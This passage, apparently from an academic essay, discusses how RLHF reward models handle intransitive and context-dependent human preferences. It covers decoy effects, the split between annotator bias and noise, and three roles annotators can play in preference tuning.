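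*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers an explanation like the one Regenwetter and colleagues gave for people. It describes a model's choices as a mixture of several rankings, each internally consistent, rather than treating cycles as noise around one ranking. If this is right, fitting one score per response averages over rankings that a developer might want to keep separate, such as one that favours caution and another that favours helpfulness.

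### Three replies

Defenders of a single utility can treat inconsistency as noise. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) say that each item has a latent true value, and that judgments of it vary because people use subjective criteria, weigh those criteria differently, and perceive differences poorly. Only poor perception is clearly an error, since the other two causes could just as well be differences in taste. Their experiments use simulated items with assigned true values, so they can compare methods of estimating such values but can't test whether people have them.

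It is still reasonable to treat much of the inconsistency between repeated judgments as noise. But this doesn't work for decoys and preference reversals, because they push most people in the same direction. If a thousand annotators see the same decoy, their judgments will give a precise estimate of a preference that the decoy helped to create.

A different reply is that the true utility belongs to the person as they would be with better information and more time to reflect. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, show one way to write this down. Let $a_j$ be the amount of feature $j$ in a response, $\theta_j$ how much the annotator really values it, and $w_j$ the distortion from bias or haste. Then

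$$\text{utility}=\sum_j\theta_j a_j,\qquad \text{score behind the labels}=\sum_j\theta_j w_j a_j.$$

Suppose an annotator values accuracy at 3 and length at 1, but haste multiplies the weight of length by 4. An unbiased annotator who valued accuracy at 3 and length at 4 would label every pair the same way. Comparisons reveal only the products $\theta_j w_j$, so separating the two factors requires other evidence, such as labels from the same people after they have checked the facts.

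Tversky's students give this reply some support. When the experimenter explained transitivity to them, they were almost certain that their own preferences were transitive, so they seem to have accepted it as a standard. But giving up any one of the preferences in a cycle would break it, and the standard doesn't determine which one to give up. *Rational Intransitive Preferences* (2022) argues that rationality does not always require transitivity. If so, even a perfectly reflective annotator might have no coherent utility.

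A developer can also give up on recovering a utility and ask only whether the scores are useful. *Skywork-Reward-V2* takes roughly this position. It accepts that human preferences are often circular and depend on context, and uses the Bradley–Terry model as a smooth approximation to them. This defence is sound if the scores only have to rank responses, but weaker if the size of the differences between scores matters. The developer also needs a separate measure of usefulness. If that measure is win rates, context and format can influence the test in the same way as the training data.

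### Whose judgment is the target?

How much this matters depends on why the developer is asking people. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard form of preference tuning. Annotators can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider, provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, or, as representatives of the public, have the authority to decide how the system should behave. The correct training target is different for each role.

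| Role of annotators | Target | Disagreement | Is agreement between annotators a good check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | The designers' judgment | Error | Yes |
| Evidence about facts | The truth | Error | Yes |
| Evidence about a community | The spread of its views | Part of the answer | No |
| Authority | The result of a fair procedure | For the procedure to settle | No |

Coyne classes InstructGPT as a case of extension. Its developers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, and they tended to reject applicants for labelling work who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time. On this reading, it is legitimate to assume a shared utility and treat dissent as noise. But that utility is the designers' own, and they are as susceptible to decoy effects and preference reversals as anyone else.

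Majority votes make sense if annotators provide evidence about a fact, such as whether a drug dose is correct. If five annotators are each right 80 per cent of the time, their majority will be right 94 per cent of the time. This figure holds only if their errors are independent, which they won't be if all five share a habit such as trusting longer answers.

When labels are evidence about a community, the developer wants to know how opinion is divided. If 60 per cent of people find a joke offensive, the correct result is 60 per cent, and a label that records only the majority's view discards that figure. A model that predicts the vote share for each pair is more useful here than one that gives each response a single score.

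Under the authority reading, there may be no correct utility to recover. A vote counts because of who casts it, and citizens can vote without having a transitive ranking of the candidates. Choosing a loss then becomes choosing a voting rule, which needs a moral defence as well as a statistical one. The annotators must also represent the public, and a few dozen contractors do not. Decoys and compromise effects are especially troubling because they let whoever draws up the lists of responses influence a decision that should belong to the voters.

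Many projects mix these roles. InstructGPT's annotators were asked to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without being told whose standard to use. Some may have applied company policy, others their own views, and others what they thought most people believe. Coyne suggests that this vagueness may partly explain why annotators often agree so little. If so, some of the apparent noise comes from people answering different questions, and clearer instructions would reduce it.

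Coyne recommends collecting separate judgments for separate qualities. Designers could decide on tone, knowledgeable annotators could check facts, and a representative group could decide whether a chatbot should take a position on a political controversy. This would make each target clearer, but a policy still has to combine the results. Pairwise losses give each quality's score its own arbitrary unit, so somebody must decide how much accuracy is worth a given improvement in tone. Coyne points out that we also need to decide whether designers, evidence or the public should settle that trade-off.
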